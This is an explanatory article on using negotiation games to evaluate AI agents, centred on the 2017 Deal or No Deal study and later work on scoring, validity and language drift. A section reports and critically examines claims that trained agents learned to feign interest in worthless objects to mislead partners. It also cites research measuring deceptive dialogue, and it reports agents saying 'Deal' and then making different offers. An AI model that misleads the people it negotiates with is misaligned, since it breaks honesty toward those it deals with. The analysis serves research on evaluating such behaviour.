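# Negotiation as a test of AI agents: what the score shows about reasoning and communication

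## Why negotiation is used to test AI agents

In a negotiation, parties who want different things look for terms that all of them prefer to no agreement. Researchers use negotiation to test AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps, now usually with a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text). The test in its present form goes back to *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook AI Research. They collected 5,808 typed conversations in which two people divided a handful of objects, then trained programs to do the same. They chose the task because negotiations "require complex communication and reasoning skills, but success is easy to measure".

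Success in a negotiation game is easy to measure because the game's designers fix a payoff for every possible outcome in advance. But whether a high payoff requires complex communication and reasoning depends on the game and the other player, and in some games a player can get a perfect score with very little of either.

### The basic terms

The simplest negotiation is over the price of one item. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle over an item that cost the seller $1,000 and was worth $1,100 to the buyer. Each copy knew only its own figure, which economists call a private value. These figures were also their reservation values, the worst terms each could accept without being worse off than with no deal. In real negotiations, a reservation value usually comes from a BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated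 agreement), which is what a party gets if talks fail. For example, a buyer who can get the same item elsewhere for $1,100 has no reason to pay more.

Any price between the two figures suits both sides better than walking away. This range is called the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA). If the buyer's limit had been $950, the ZOPA would have been empty and the right result would have been no deal. Conventions differ on whether the ZOPA includes its end points. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) includes them. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out, since a party with nothing to gain may well prefer to walk away, given the effort and risk.

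A party's surplus is what a deal gives it beyond its no-deal payoff. Let *s* be the seller's reservation value, *b* the buyer's and *p* the price. The seller's surplus is *p* − *s* and the buyer's is *b* − *p*, so the joint surplus is *b* − *s*, which doesn't depend on the price. If *s* is $1,000 and *b* is $1,100, a price of $1,040 gives the seller $40 and the buyer $60, which are surplus shares of 40% and 60%. At $1,090 the shares are 90% and 10%, but the joint surplus is still $100. Bargaining over a single issue is therefore nearly all value claiming, which means trying to get a larger share of the joint surplus. The parties lose value only if they fail to make a deal that would have benefited both.

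When a negotiation covers several issues, the parties can also increase their joint surplus, which is called value creation. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky et al., 2024) illustrates this with two people sharing a pizza. If Alice and Bob are both hungry, every slice she gets is one he loses. If both like cheese, they agree on the topping but still have to find that out. If Alice is much hungrier than Bob, and he cares a lot about a thick crust, he can give up some slices in exchange for the crust, and both end up happier than if they had split everything evenly.

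A deal is Pareto optimal when nobody can improve it for one party without making another worse off. Two parties can bargain hard and still miss such a deal because neither finds out what the other cares about. Researchers call a setting semi-cooperative when the parties want different things but all gain from agreeing. Most public datasets involve either one issue or several. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classifies haggling over second-hand goods and appeals for donations as contests over a fixed amount, and job interviews and the division of objects as tasks that leave room for trades.

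### One book, one hat and three balls

In the game that Lewis and colleagues designed, two players see the same five to seven objects, and each sees a private list of what the objects are worth to them. The values add up to 10 for each player. Every object is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they cannot both score 10. If the players reach no deal, each scores 0, so a player's surplus equals their score.

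In one of the paper's dialogues, a person and an agent, one of the trained programs, negotiate over a book, a hat and three balls. The person values the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The agent values the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at 0. There are sixteen ways to divide the objects, and the table shows seven of them, along with the no-deal outcome for comparison.

| Agent gets | Person gets | Agent's score | Person's score | Joint surplus | Pareto optimal? |
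|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book, hat | Three balls | 10 | 6 | 16 | Yes |
| Book | Hat, three balls | 6 | 7 | 13 | Yes |
| Hat | Book, three balls | 4 | 9 | 13 | Yes |
| Nothing | Everything | 0 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Book, hat, one ball | Two balls | 10 | 4 | 14 | No |
| Everything | Nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 | No |
| Hat, three balls | Book | 4 | 3 | 7 | No |
| No deal | No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The four Pareto optimal divisions are exactly those in which the person gets all three balls, because a ball given to the agent is worth nothing to anyone. Pareto optimality is a weak standard, though, since it allows the division in which the agent gets nothing, which is outside the ZOPA.

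The agent opened by offering the balls in return for the hat and the book, which is the top row of the table. The person refused and asked for just the book, leaving the agent the rest. That would have given the agent 4 points instead of 10, and the person 3 instead of 6. The agent repeated its offer, the person checked that it included all three balls, and they agreed. The agent scored 10 points out of 10 and the person scored 6.

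Lewis and colleagues present this as an example of an agent stubbornly holding out for the maximum, and it did have to hold out once. But it didn't need to work out what the person wanted, trade one thing for another, or persuade anyone. A fixed rule of asking for every object it valued and giving away the rest would have done as well. That rule works here because the two sets of values hardly conflict, with six of the person's ten points in objects that are worthless to the agent.

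Another dialogue in the same paper shows how much that matters. The players divide three books, three hats and a ball. The person values each book at 2 and the other objects at 1 each, while the agent values each hat at 2 and the other objects at 1 each. Under the fixed rule, the agent would now ask for everything and leave the person with nothing, an offer few people would take. In the actual deal, the agent got the hats and the ball, for 7 points, and the person got the books, for 6. Their combined 13 points is the highest total these values allow. An agent that scores 7 here may well have shown more skill than one that scores 10 with the book and the hat in the earlier dialogue.

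### The case for the test

The main attraction of negotiation as a test is that its payoff is easy to score. Lewis and colleagues noted that programs that only chat are hard to evaluate because many different replies to the same remark are reasonable. A price negotiation, however long, produces what Deng and colleagues describe as a yes or no (whether the deal closed) and a number (the price).

Negotiation also has no fixed answer key. Ordinary benchmarks consist of questions with set answers, and because developers rarely disclose what their models were trained on, outsiders have trouble ruling out that the training data included those questions. Davidson and colleagues gave this as one of their main reasons for using negotiation. Both parties determine the outcome of a negotiation, so even a model trained on many old transcripts must respond to what the other party does.

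A set of exam questions becomes less useful once most models can answer them, but a negotiation test gets harder as models improve, because a stronger counterpart is harder to negotiate with. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe their business-school cases as resistant to saturation. Some scores resist saturation better than others. The best models of 2026 already close nearly every possible deal, but they still differ in the terms they get. The scores are also relative, like chess ratings, because the difficulty depends on the counterpart.

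Negotiation requires reasoning because each side has hidden information. Neither knows the other's reservation value, and in a price negotiation neither knows whether a zone of possible agreement (ZOPA) exists, so each has to infer these things from offers and messages. According to Bergemann and colleagues, an agent must simultaneously keep to its own limit under pressure over many rounds, obtain as much surplus as it can, and coordinate with the other side so that they don't miss a worthwhile deal. They point out that other agent work also requires following instructions over many turns, pursuing an objective and coordinating under uncertainty.

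Hidden information also makes it hard to say what a perfect result would be. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller with private values if it must also give both of them reason to be truthful, leave neither worse off and use no outside money. Some worthwhile trades will therefore be lost when both sides act strategically. Deng and colleagues found that their Gemini agents traded in around 92% of cases, whereas theoretical upper bounds for related settings are around 74%. The comparison is loose because no existing theory matches their set-up exactly, but the agents may have closed so many deals because they bargained less hard than rational players would. In that case, the high figure would not be evidence of strategic skill.

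Finally, the test resembles work that people want agents to do. In 2024, Deng and colleagues called bargaining by automated agents a natural next step for online commerce. In 2026, PYMNTS reported in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* that agents were already negotiating supplier contracts. This use makes a valid test more valuable, but it doesn't show that any particular test is valid.

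### From skill to score

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the skill it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things like personality, which nobody can observe directly, and AI researchers have adopted it for much the same reason. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon (say, multi-step reasoning), a task that stands in for it (school mathematics problems), a metric (the share of exact answers) and a claim about the phenomenon. Problems can arise at any of these steps. The paper's team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) adds that researchers often report benchmark results as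 though they were capabilities.

The first difficulty in testing negotiation is that people disagree about what a good negotiator is. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) replaces profit as the sole standard with a measure closer to human preferences about both the process and the result. Even if everyone agreed on a definition, such as the ability to infer what the other side wants and to use language to reach good terms, an agent's score would also depend on the scenario, the scoring rule, the counterpart, the language channel and chance.

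As the example of the book and the hat showed, the scenario can affect the score. An average over many randomly drawn scenarios mixes easy ones with hard ones, so it depends on that mix as well as on the agent.

The scoring rule can matter as much. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that language models bargaining over supply-chain contracts reached agreement 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the available joint surplus. The same negotiations score 66.2% when the scoring rule penalises delay, because the models took about three rounds on average. A program that followed the theoretically optimal strategy needed 1.25 rounds and kept 96.4%. The 95.4% and 66.2% figures are both correct, and which one reflects the models' skill depends on whether delay matters in the intended use.

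Even an agreement has to be defined before it can be counted. Davidson and colleagues recorded a soft agreement when the two agents' private notes matched, and a hard agreement when both agents also said a set phrase. When each model negotiated against a copy of itself, Claude 2 reached more soft agreements than GPT-3.5 (61% to 46%) but fewer hard ones (26% to 40%). These models date from 2023 and the percentages are only of historical interest, but the ranking reversed solely because the definition of agreement changed.

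Every score depends partly on the counterpart. In the dialogue about three books and three hats, the agent had offered the person one book and the ball, which would have meant 8 points for itself and 3 for the person. The person then proposed the trade that produced the largest joint surplus, with all the books for one side and everything else for the other, and the agent accepted. The counterpart largely created the value in that deal, but both scores include it. Pairing a model with a copy of itself does not solve the problem. As Davidson and colleagues point out, a model that cooperates readily does well with its own copy but may do badly against a model that exploits its willingness to cooperate.

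Negotiation is supposed to test language as much as reasoning, but designs differ greatly in how much language they allow. Lewis and colleagues let the players type whatever they liked. Deng and colleagues allowed only five kinds of message (an offer, an acceptance, a rejection, a counteroffer, or an end to the conversation), so a good result in their game is evidence of skill at pricing but almost no evidence of skill at persuasion. Free conversation is harder to score. Bergemann and colleagues observe that a price mentioned in conversation may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market, and a computer scoring thousands of dialogues cannot easily tell which. They therefore kept the chat but had their agents make binding offers through a separate command. In Lewis and colleagues' 2017 game, both players entered the agreed division independently and got nothing if their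 entries differed, so a misunderstanding was penalized as heavily as a breakdown in the talks.

Chance also affects the score. Designers often draw the values at random, and a language model given the same prompt twice will often write two different messages. Davidson and colleagues removed some of the luck by having each agent play both roles and both starting positions and averaging the results. They ran most models more than 25 times but GPT-4 only about 15 times on average, because of the expense. GPT-4 had a soft agreement rate of 28% with a standard error of 7 points, and Cohere's Command model had a rate of 36% with a standard error of 8 points. Luck alone could easily produce that 8-point gap. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

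To check whether a negotiation score measures the intended skills, one can compare it with other measures. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) adopts an approach from psychology in which a measure counts as valid if it correlates with others in the pattern that theory predicts. A valid negotiation score should rise with a model's ability to guess the other side's preferences and depend little on whether the model can format its final answer correctly.

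### A semi-verifiable task

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, place negotiation between mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer or run the code, and open-ended writing, which needs human judges or a language model in their place. Negotiation is "semi-verifiable" because anyone can check whether the parties agreed and on what terms, but not the reasoning and word choices that led to that outcome.

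The checkable part of a negotiation is reliable enough to use for training. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a buyer a reward of 1.0 if it drives the price down to the seller's cost and 0.0 if it spends its whole budget or fails to agree, and ranks walking away above any deal that exceeds the budget. The paper calls this reward "purely verifiable". This doesn't really conflict with Zhang and colleagues, because the reward concerns only the price.

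A high payoff in a negotiation is weaker evidence of good reasoning than a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem. A student can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning and an automatic checker will pass it, but a hard problem leaves few ways to do this, and its answer does not depend on who set it. In negotiation, an agent can get a high payoff because the scenario was easy or the counterpart obliging, and a sound negotiator can get nothing from someone who refuses every reasonable offer. The payoff is also hard to judge on its own, because the best result available depends on what the counterpart would have accepted, which is usually unknown.

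Some researchers have tried to test directly what the score leaves unverified. Davidson and colleagues asked each model to write down privately, before every message, which offers it would accept and which it thought the other side would accept, then compared these notes with its offers. GPT-4's offers were consistent with its own stated limits 91% of the time, compared with 79% for chat-bison, a Google model from the same period. This check catches contradictions, but a consistent model can still bargain badly, and its notes may not reflect the process that produced the offer. Zhang and colleagues instead replace the counterpart with a simulator whose hidden values and rules the examiner knows, so the examiner can calculate what the agent could have obtained and compare it with what it got.

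## Deal or No Deal: agents trained on human negotiations

The agent that held out for the book and the hat was one of four that Lewis and colleagues built in 2017. All four were small networks that learned English only from the game's transcripts, so their scores don't show how well current models negotiate. The study still matters for validity because the same agents scored very differently against a program than against people.

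### Learning to imitate people

The 5,808 dialogues came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They covered 2,236 scenarios, each with its own objects and private values. Workers earned $0.15 per dialogue, plus $0.05 if they got the maximum score. After ten turns they could give up and take zero points. They reached a deal in 80.1% of dialogues and averaged 6.0 points, and 76.9% of their deals were Pareto optimal. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each. The researchers held back 252 scenarios to test the agents on situations they had not trained on.

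The first agent learned only to imitate. Each dialogue became two training examples, one from each player's side. An example began with six numbers giving the count and value of each type of object. Next came the conversation, with markers showing who wrote what, and then six numbers giving the final division. The agent was a recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. It learned to predict each word from the earlier words and one player's values, and then to predict the division from the whole conversation. Training minimised

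*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier words, *g*) − *α* Σ log *p*(*o*ⱼ | whole dialogue, *g*)

where *g* is the player's list of objects and values, *x*ₜ is the word at position *t*, *o*ⱼ is one of the six numbers in the division, and *α* is a weight, set at 0.5. The first sum is large when the network gives a low probability to the words people actually wrote, and the second when it gives a low probability to the deal they recorded.

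This formula does not reward good deals. The network learns to predict what a person with these values would probably write next, and people often write "deal". Lewis and colleagues found that the resulting agent was fluent but too willing to compromise. Because the network predicts both players' words, it can also stand in for a human partner, and the researchers used it that way in both of their improvements.

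### Training on the score and planning ahead

The first improvement was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its actions bring. One copy of the imitation agent negotiated against another copy, which stayed fixed. At the end of each conversation the learning agent received its score *r*, which was zero if the two copies recorded different divisions. The training procedure then made each word the agent had written more or less likely, in proportion to

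*γ*^(*T*−*t*) × (*r* − *μ*)

where *μ* is the running average of past scores, *T* is the length of the dialogue, *t* is the word's position and *γ* is 0.95. An above-average score therefore reinforced everything the agent had written in that conversation, especially the later words. The procedure had no way of knowing which words had earned the points, so it relied on helpful words turning up more often in good conversations than in bad ones, over 4,086 simulated conversations. After every four of these updates, the researchers made one ordinary update on the human dialogues to keep the agent's language close to English.

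The second improvement, dialogue rollouts, changed how the agent chose a message and left the network as it was. At each turn, the agent generated 10 candidate messages. For each candidate it then simulated five continuations to the end of the conversation, writing both players' words itself, and predicted the division each would lead to. It sent the candidate *u* with the highest expected reward:

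*R*(*u*) = E[*r*(*o*) × *p*(*o* | *x*)]

Here *x* is a simulated dialogue that begins with the real conversation so far and the candidate message, *o* is the predicted division, *r*(*o*) is its value to the agent, and E is the average over the simulations. The value is multiplied by *p*(*o* | *x*), the probability the network assigns to that division, because the players score nothing if they record different deals. A division worth 10 points with a probability of 0.6 therefore counts as 6.

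These estimates were rough because each candidate was simulated only five times. They also depended on the simulated partner, whose replies came from a network given only the agent's own values.

### Results against a program and against people

The researchers tested the imitation agent, two agents with one improvement each, and an agent with both. Each agent negotiated with the imitation agent and with people on Mechanical Turk. In the table, the agent's score comes first in each pair of scores, and the overall score counts a failed negotiation as zero.

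| Agent | Counterpart | Deal rate | Overall score | Pareto optimal deals | Score when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation agent | 87.9% | 5.4 vs. 5.5 | 49.6% | 6.2 vs. 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation agent | 89.9% | 7.1 vs. 4.2 | 58.6% | 7.9 vs. 4.7 |
| Rollouts | Imitation agent | 92.9% | 7.3 vs. 5.1 | 63.7% | 7.9 vs. 5.5 |
| Both | Imitation agent | 94.4% | 8.3 vs. 4.2 | 74.8% | 8.8 vs. 4.5 |
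| Imitation | People | 76.5% | 4.7 vs. 5.8 | 66.2% | 6.2 vs. 7.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | People | 67.3% | 4.3 vs. 5.0 | 69.1% | 6.4 vs. 7.5 |
| Rollouts | People | 72.1% | 5.2 vs. 5.4 | 78.3% | 7.1 vs. 7.4 |
| Both | People | 57.2% | 4.6 vs. 4.2 | 82.4% | 8.0 vs. 7.1 |

The agent trained with reinforcement learning and using rollouts scored nearly twice as much as the imitation agent it negotiated against, and they reached a deal in 94.4% of negotiations. This test favoured the improved agents, because reinforcement learning included thousands of practice conversations with the same opponent, and rollouts used a copy of that opponent to predict its replies.

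Against people, the same agent reached a deal in only 57.2% of negotiations. It still outscored its partners, by 4.6 to 4.2, and Lewis and colleagues wrote in a blog post that their best agent's performance "matched that of human negotiators". But its score was slightly below the 4.7 that the plain imitation agent scored against people. It came out ahead only because its partners scored much less than the imitation agent's partners, who averaged 5.8. The two sides' combined score was 8.8, compared with 10.5 when people negotiated with the imitation agent. A user who cared only about their own points would have done best with the rollouts agent, which averaged 5.2.

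The paper also states that agents trained with reinforcement learning outperformed the imitation agent in negotiations with people. They scored higher in the deals they completed (6.4 points to 6.2) but lower across all negotiations (4.3 to 4.7). The table gives no margins of error, so gaps this small may be due to chance.

Counting only completed deals also makes a stubborn agent look better than it is. An agent that refuses to compromise tends to reach deals when its partner wants different objects, as in the book and hat example. The rise in Pareto optimal deals has a similar explanation. Any deal that gives an agent everything it values and its partner everything else is Pareto optimal, since the partner can gain only at the agent's expense.

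The gap between the two tests arose mainly because the improved agents tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn. The imitation agent usually gave in, but people often preferred zero points to giving in to an uncompromising partner. The agent with both improvements averaged 7.2 turns per conversation, against 5.3 for the imitation agent. It also began some messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a different offer, which frustrated people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned a pattern from the human dialogues, where messages that begin this way usually come at the end and rarely lead to further bargaining.

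The payment scheme may also have made it easier to walk away. When the researchers collected the dialogues, they paid a bonus only for a perfect score, so a worker who could not get 10 points earned as much from no deal as from a deal worth 6. If the same terms applied in the tests, refusing a stubborn partner cost people no money. The workers had also been told that their partner was human, and they may have been punishing what they took to be a person's greed.

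### The claim that the agents learned to deceive

Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". They reported numerous cases in which an agent showed interest in an object that was worth nothing to it and later "compromised" by giving it up. In one that they printed, the players divide four books, two hats and a ball. The agent values each hat at 5 and everything else at 0. The person values each book at 1 and each of the other objects at 2. The agent offers the ball in return for everything else. The person refuses, saying the ball is worth nothing to them. The agent then asks for just the hats and the person agrees, which gives the agent 10 points and the person 6.

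The agent never states what anything is worth to it, and the only false statement in the dialogue is the person's remark about the ball. But asking for something usually implies wanting it, so the opening demand could have misled the person about the books. The transcript can't show whether it did, because nobody asked the person what they believed. It also can't show whether the demand helped, since the agent might have got the same deal by asking for just the hats at the start.

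The reward also doesn't show whether the agent intended to deceive its partner. It counts only the agent's points, not what the partner believes. The books were worth nothing to the agent, so it would have scored 10 with or without them. Training and planning could favour feigned interest only if conversations that began that way tended to earn the agent more points. This is possible, and Lewis and colleagues expected it. They noted that the human players were generally honest, so an agent that only imitated them would be unlikely to send a deceptive message, but such a message might still earn a high reward in rollouts. The simulated scores of the ten candidate openings would be relevant evidence, but the paper doesn't report them.

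There are at least three simpler explanations:

- **Imitation.** People often open with a large demand and then retreat, and the agent learned from people. The blog post itself describes feigned interest as a tactic that people use regularly. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, studied a closely related tactic, in which a negotiator pretends to disagree on an issue where both sides want the same outcome. Participants in their laboratory negotiations used it 28% of the time.
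- **Indifference.** Asking for worthless books costs an agent nothing if its partner agrees, so an agent that pursues only its own points has no reason to leave them out.
- **Error.** The network wrote one word at a time without first settling on a meaning. In later work on the same game, Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, found that such models sometimes insist on an object and offer it to the partner in the same message. A mistaken demand that the agent drops a turn later looks just like a feint.

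Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticise recent research on AI scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and not stating a null hypothesis. They compare it to the 1970s studies that credited apes with language based on a few striking signs. The same criticisms apply here. A proper test would count how often the agent asks for objects that are worthless to it, compare that rate with the imitation agent's and with people's, and check whether those requests lead to better deals.

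The disagreement is partly about what deception means. Many philosophers require an intention to create a false belief. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) avoid the question of whether AI systems have beliefs or goals by defining deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Even this definition requires evidence that false beliefs occurred and were part of a pattern. The 2017 study measured neither, so it supports only the weaker claim that the agents sometimes sent potentially misleading messages and that their training did not discourage this.

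Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, later added the missing measurement of beliefs, using Deal or No Deal as one of four tasks. They used a language model to estimate a listener's beliefs before and after a conversation, then calculated how much further from the truth those beliefs had moved. On 60 dialogues that people rated for deception, this measure correlated at 0.79 with the ratings, compared with 0.67 for a count of messages that a language model judged deceptive.

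Of the four tasks, Deal or No Deal had the highest share of messages judged deceptive but the lowest score for misleading the listener. So counting suspicious messages in a transcript can be a poor way to judge how far the listener was misled. Telling the models to maximise their own score made them less misleading in this game. This is some evidence that pursuing points is not enough to produce deception. However, the models were older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, and the researchers prompted them to pursue points instead of training them to.

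### Why the agents drifted away from English

Lewis and colleagues kept one agent fixed during reinforcement learning because updating both led them away from human language. The press turned this into a story about Facebook having to shut down machines that had a secret language. The Independent corrected the story at the time, explaining that the researchers had not panicked and wanted bots that could talk to people. Dhruv Batra, a co-author of the paper, gave the technical reason for the drift in a remark quoted in The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*: "There was no reward to sticking to English language."

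The reward depended only on the division that the two agents recorded. Suppose one agent starts repeating a word to show how many hats it wants. A partner that is also learning can come to interpret the repetition correctly. The two then record matching deals and score as well as they would have in English, so training reinforces the habit. A fixed partner was trained on human dialogues and can't adapt, so messages far from ordinary English are less likely to produce a matching deal.

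Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, call this phenomenon language drift, the gradual loss of a language's syntactic and semantic properties when agents train only to complete a task. Odd grammar is easier to notice than a change in meaning. According to *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), the most severe form is pragmatic drift, in which two agents that learn together settle on uses of language that work only between them. A sentence can then look like normal English but mean something else, so rewarding natural-sounding text helps only in part. In the translation game in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), such a reward somewhat reduced drift but did not preserve meaning.

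Keeping one partner fixed doesn't fully prevent drift either. Yarats and Lewis warn that in self-play a model can find meaningless strings of words that earn a high reward because its partner wasn't trained on anything like them. This is why the 2017 team also mixed in updates on human dialogues. Even so, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts human text, rose from 5.47 for the imitation agent to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. Lewis and colleagues point out that this need not mean worse English, since a tougher negotiator will also say different things.

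Drift matters again because developers now train language models on whether their final answers are correct. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that, under mild assumptions, training on outcomes alone sets no limit on how far a model's language can move from human language. Training on example texts does set a limit, because the examples are a fixed distance from human language. The proof concerns the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which no partner has to understand. It establishes only what training permits, and in their experiments drift occurred mainly on tasks that the original model couldn't already do.

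Because of drift, a high score between two agents that trained together shows how well they coordinate with each other, but it is weak evidence that either could negotiate with anyone else.

### Separating the move from the wording

The 2017 agents used the same network to decide what to offer and how to phrase it, so training that changed one could damage the other. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) splits the task into three parts. A parser uses hand-written rules to turn each incoming message into a coarse dialogue act, such as propose(price=150). A manager chooses the next act based on the sequence so far. A generator then finds a sentence that a person wrote in a similar situation and fills in the new price or objects. Only the manager learns from the reward, so training can't corrupt the sentences.

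He and colleagues also wanted richer conversations than dividing books and hats had produced. They collected CraigslistBargain, a set of 6,682 dialogues in which people haggled over items from 1,402 real advertisements on the website Craigslist. Both players saw the listing price, and the buyer also got a private target price of 50%, 70% or 90% of that amount. The messages were about twice as long as in Deal or No Deal and used about five times as many different words. People praised the goods, appealed for sympathy and offered extras.

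The score leaves much of this out because it depends only on price. It is linear, worth 1 to the buyer at the buyer's target, 1 to the seller at the listing price, and 0 to both halfway between. In one dialogue, a television is listed at $275 and the buyer's target is $192, so the halfway point is $233.50. The buyer and seller settle on $225 with free delivery, which scores about 0.2 for the buyer and −0.2 for the seller. The delivery doesn't affect the score, although the buyer asked for it as part of the deal. The data also contain no reservation values from which to calculate a ZOPA, because the buyer's target is only an aim.

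The researchers tested agents on both games, with and without the separation. People who chatted with an agent scored it from 1 to 5 on whether it behaved in a reasonably human way.

| Agent | Deal or No Deal: rating | Deal or No Deal: score | Deal or No Deal: deal rate | Craigslist: rating | Craigslist: deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.6 | 5.5 vs. 5.3 | 78% | 4.3 | 91% |
| Imitation, word by word | 3.8 | 4.7 vs. 5.0 | 70% | 3.0 | 75% |
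| Imitation, separate moves | 3.2 | 5.2 vs. 5.0 | 67% | 3.3 | 84% |
| Separate moves with hand-written rules | 4.2 | 5.2 vs. 5.2 | 72% | 3.6 | 75% |
| Trained on own score, word by word | 1.7 | 2.9 vs. 1.8 | 33% | 1.7 | 31% |
| Trained on own score, separate moves | 2.8 | 3.3 vs. 2.3 | 38% | 2.8 | 22% |

Without the separation, training on the score ruined the language. On Craigslist, three sentences made up 81.6% of what the word-by-word agent wrote. This result does not fairly represent the 2017 agents, because He and colleagues left out the updates on human dialogues and the rollouts. With the separation, the ratings rose from 1.7 to 2.8 in both games, but deal rates stayed very low and were even lower on Craigslist.

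The agent with separate moves used sentences written by people, and people still walked away, so bad English can't be the main reason. The 2017 results could not rule that out. The record of the agent's moves shows that it made an offer and refused to change it. He and colleagues trace this refusal to the simulated partner used in training, which often gave in after a few turns of insistence.

The separation also lets researchers change the strategy while keeping the same stock of sentences. He et al. wrote rules for Deal or No Deal that made the agent estimate its partner's values, give up objects that mattered more to the partner, and take those that seemed worthless to them. With these rules, the agent reached a deal in 72% of negotiations, and each side averaged 5.2 points.

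These acts are clear, but they leave out most of what people say. In the television dialogue, the seller offers $245 with free delivery if the buyer lives nearby, and the parser records only counter(245). The delivery offer doesn't reach the manager, so the manager can't weigh it against the price. An appeal that mentions a sick mother is lost in the same way. The parser can also misclassify messages. Its keyword rules count any message containing "no" as a disagreement, so "no problem, deal" would not register as acceptance. An evaluator who looks only at the acts can judge an agent's concessions but learns almost nothing about how it persuades.

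To avoid hand-written categories, Yarats and Lewis built a system that learned 50 codes for each set of objects. It grouped messages by what tended to happen next in the conversation instead of by their wording. Reinforcement learning then adjusted only the choice of code. Agents repeated the same message in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for a version of the earlier method. Against people, the new agent scored 6.26 and the older design scored 6.01. The new agent also got slightly higher ratings for its language. The paper gives no deal rates for these tests, so it is unclear whether people walked away less often. The codes are harder to interpret than He and colleagues' acts because they have no labels, so a researcher has to read sample messages to guess what each one means.

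### What large language models changed

In early 2024, Zhan and colleagues reported a few studies that did not train a model for the game. Instead, the researcher describes the rules and private values in a prompt, and a model such as GPT-4 negotiates using what it has already learned from other text. Human dialogues are then useful mainly as a source of scenarios and a record of how people play. Prompting also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so two copies can negotiate at any length without the drift that training caused in 2017.

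In 2017, an agent could lose points because it contradicted itself or repeated a phrase until its partner gave up. Nearly every model can now hold a conversation well enough for a simple game, so a low score is more likely to reflect the model's offers, its judgement of the counterpart or its instructions. The score is therefore a better measure of strategy than it was in 2017, but a worse measure of conversational ability.

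It has also become harder to find out where a tactic came from. Lewis and colleagues knew every dialogue their agents had learned from, so they could check that 76% of the messages the imitation agent sent in self-play appeared word for word in the training data. They could have searched the same data for feigned interest in worthless objects. Outside researchers usually can't do this with a large language model, which was probably trained on negotiation manuals and may have been trained on the Deal or No Deal dialogues, since Facebook published them. When such a model opens by demanding something it doesn't need, the transcript doesn't show whether it worked out that the demand would help or repeated well-known advice.

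## Dialogue agents whose goals are shared, partly shared or opposed

A negotiation can end without a deal because the parties misunderstood each other or because one of them understood the terms and refused them. In Deal or No Deal, the score is zero in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to change only the players' goals, keeping the objects and private values the same.

### One task, three payoffs

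Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, did this by adding a single weight to the payoff. Let *X* be the points a player gets from its own objects and *Y* the points the other player gets. Each player then tries to maximise

*R* = *X* + *λY*

where *λ* lies between −1 and 1. At *λ* = 0 this is the original, semi-cooperative game. At *λ* = 1 both players receive the combined total, so their goals are identical. At *λ* = −1 each player's payoff is its lead over the other, so one player's gain is always the other's loss.

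The dialogue about a book, a hat and three balls shows the effect. The balls are worth nothing to the agent and 2 points each to the person. Each pair in the table lists the agent's payoff first.

| Agent gets | Person gets | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 0 | *λ* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book, hat | Three balls | 16, 16 | 10, 6 | 4, −4 |
| Book, hat, one ball | Two balls | 14, 14 | 10, 4 | 6, −6 |
| Everything | Nothing | 10, 10 | 10, 0 | 10, −10 |
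| Book | Hat, three balls | 13, 13 | 6, 7 | −1, 1 |
| No deal | No deal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With shared goals, both players want the top row and only have to find it, which they can do by telling each other what the objects are worth. In the original game the agent scores 10 in each of the top three rows, so its score doesn't depend on who gets the balls. It has a reason to hand them over if it puts any positive weight on the other player's score, and to keep them if that weight is negative.

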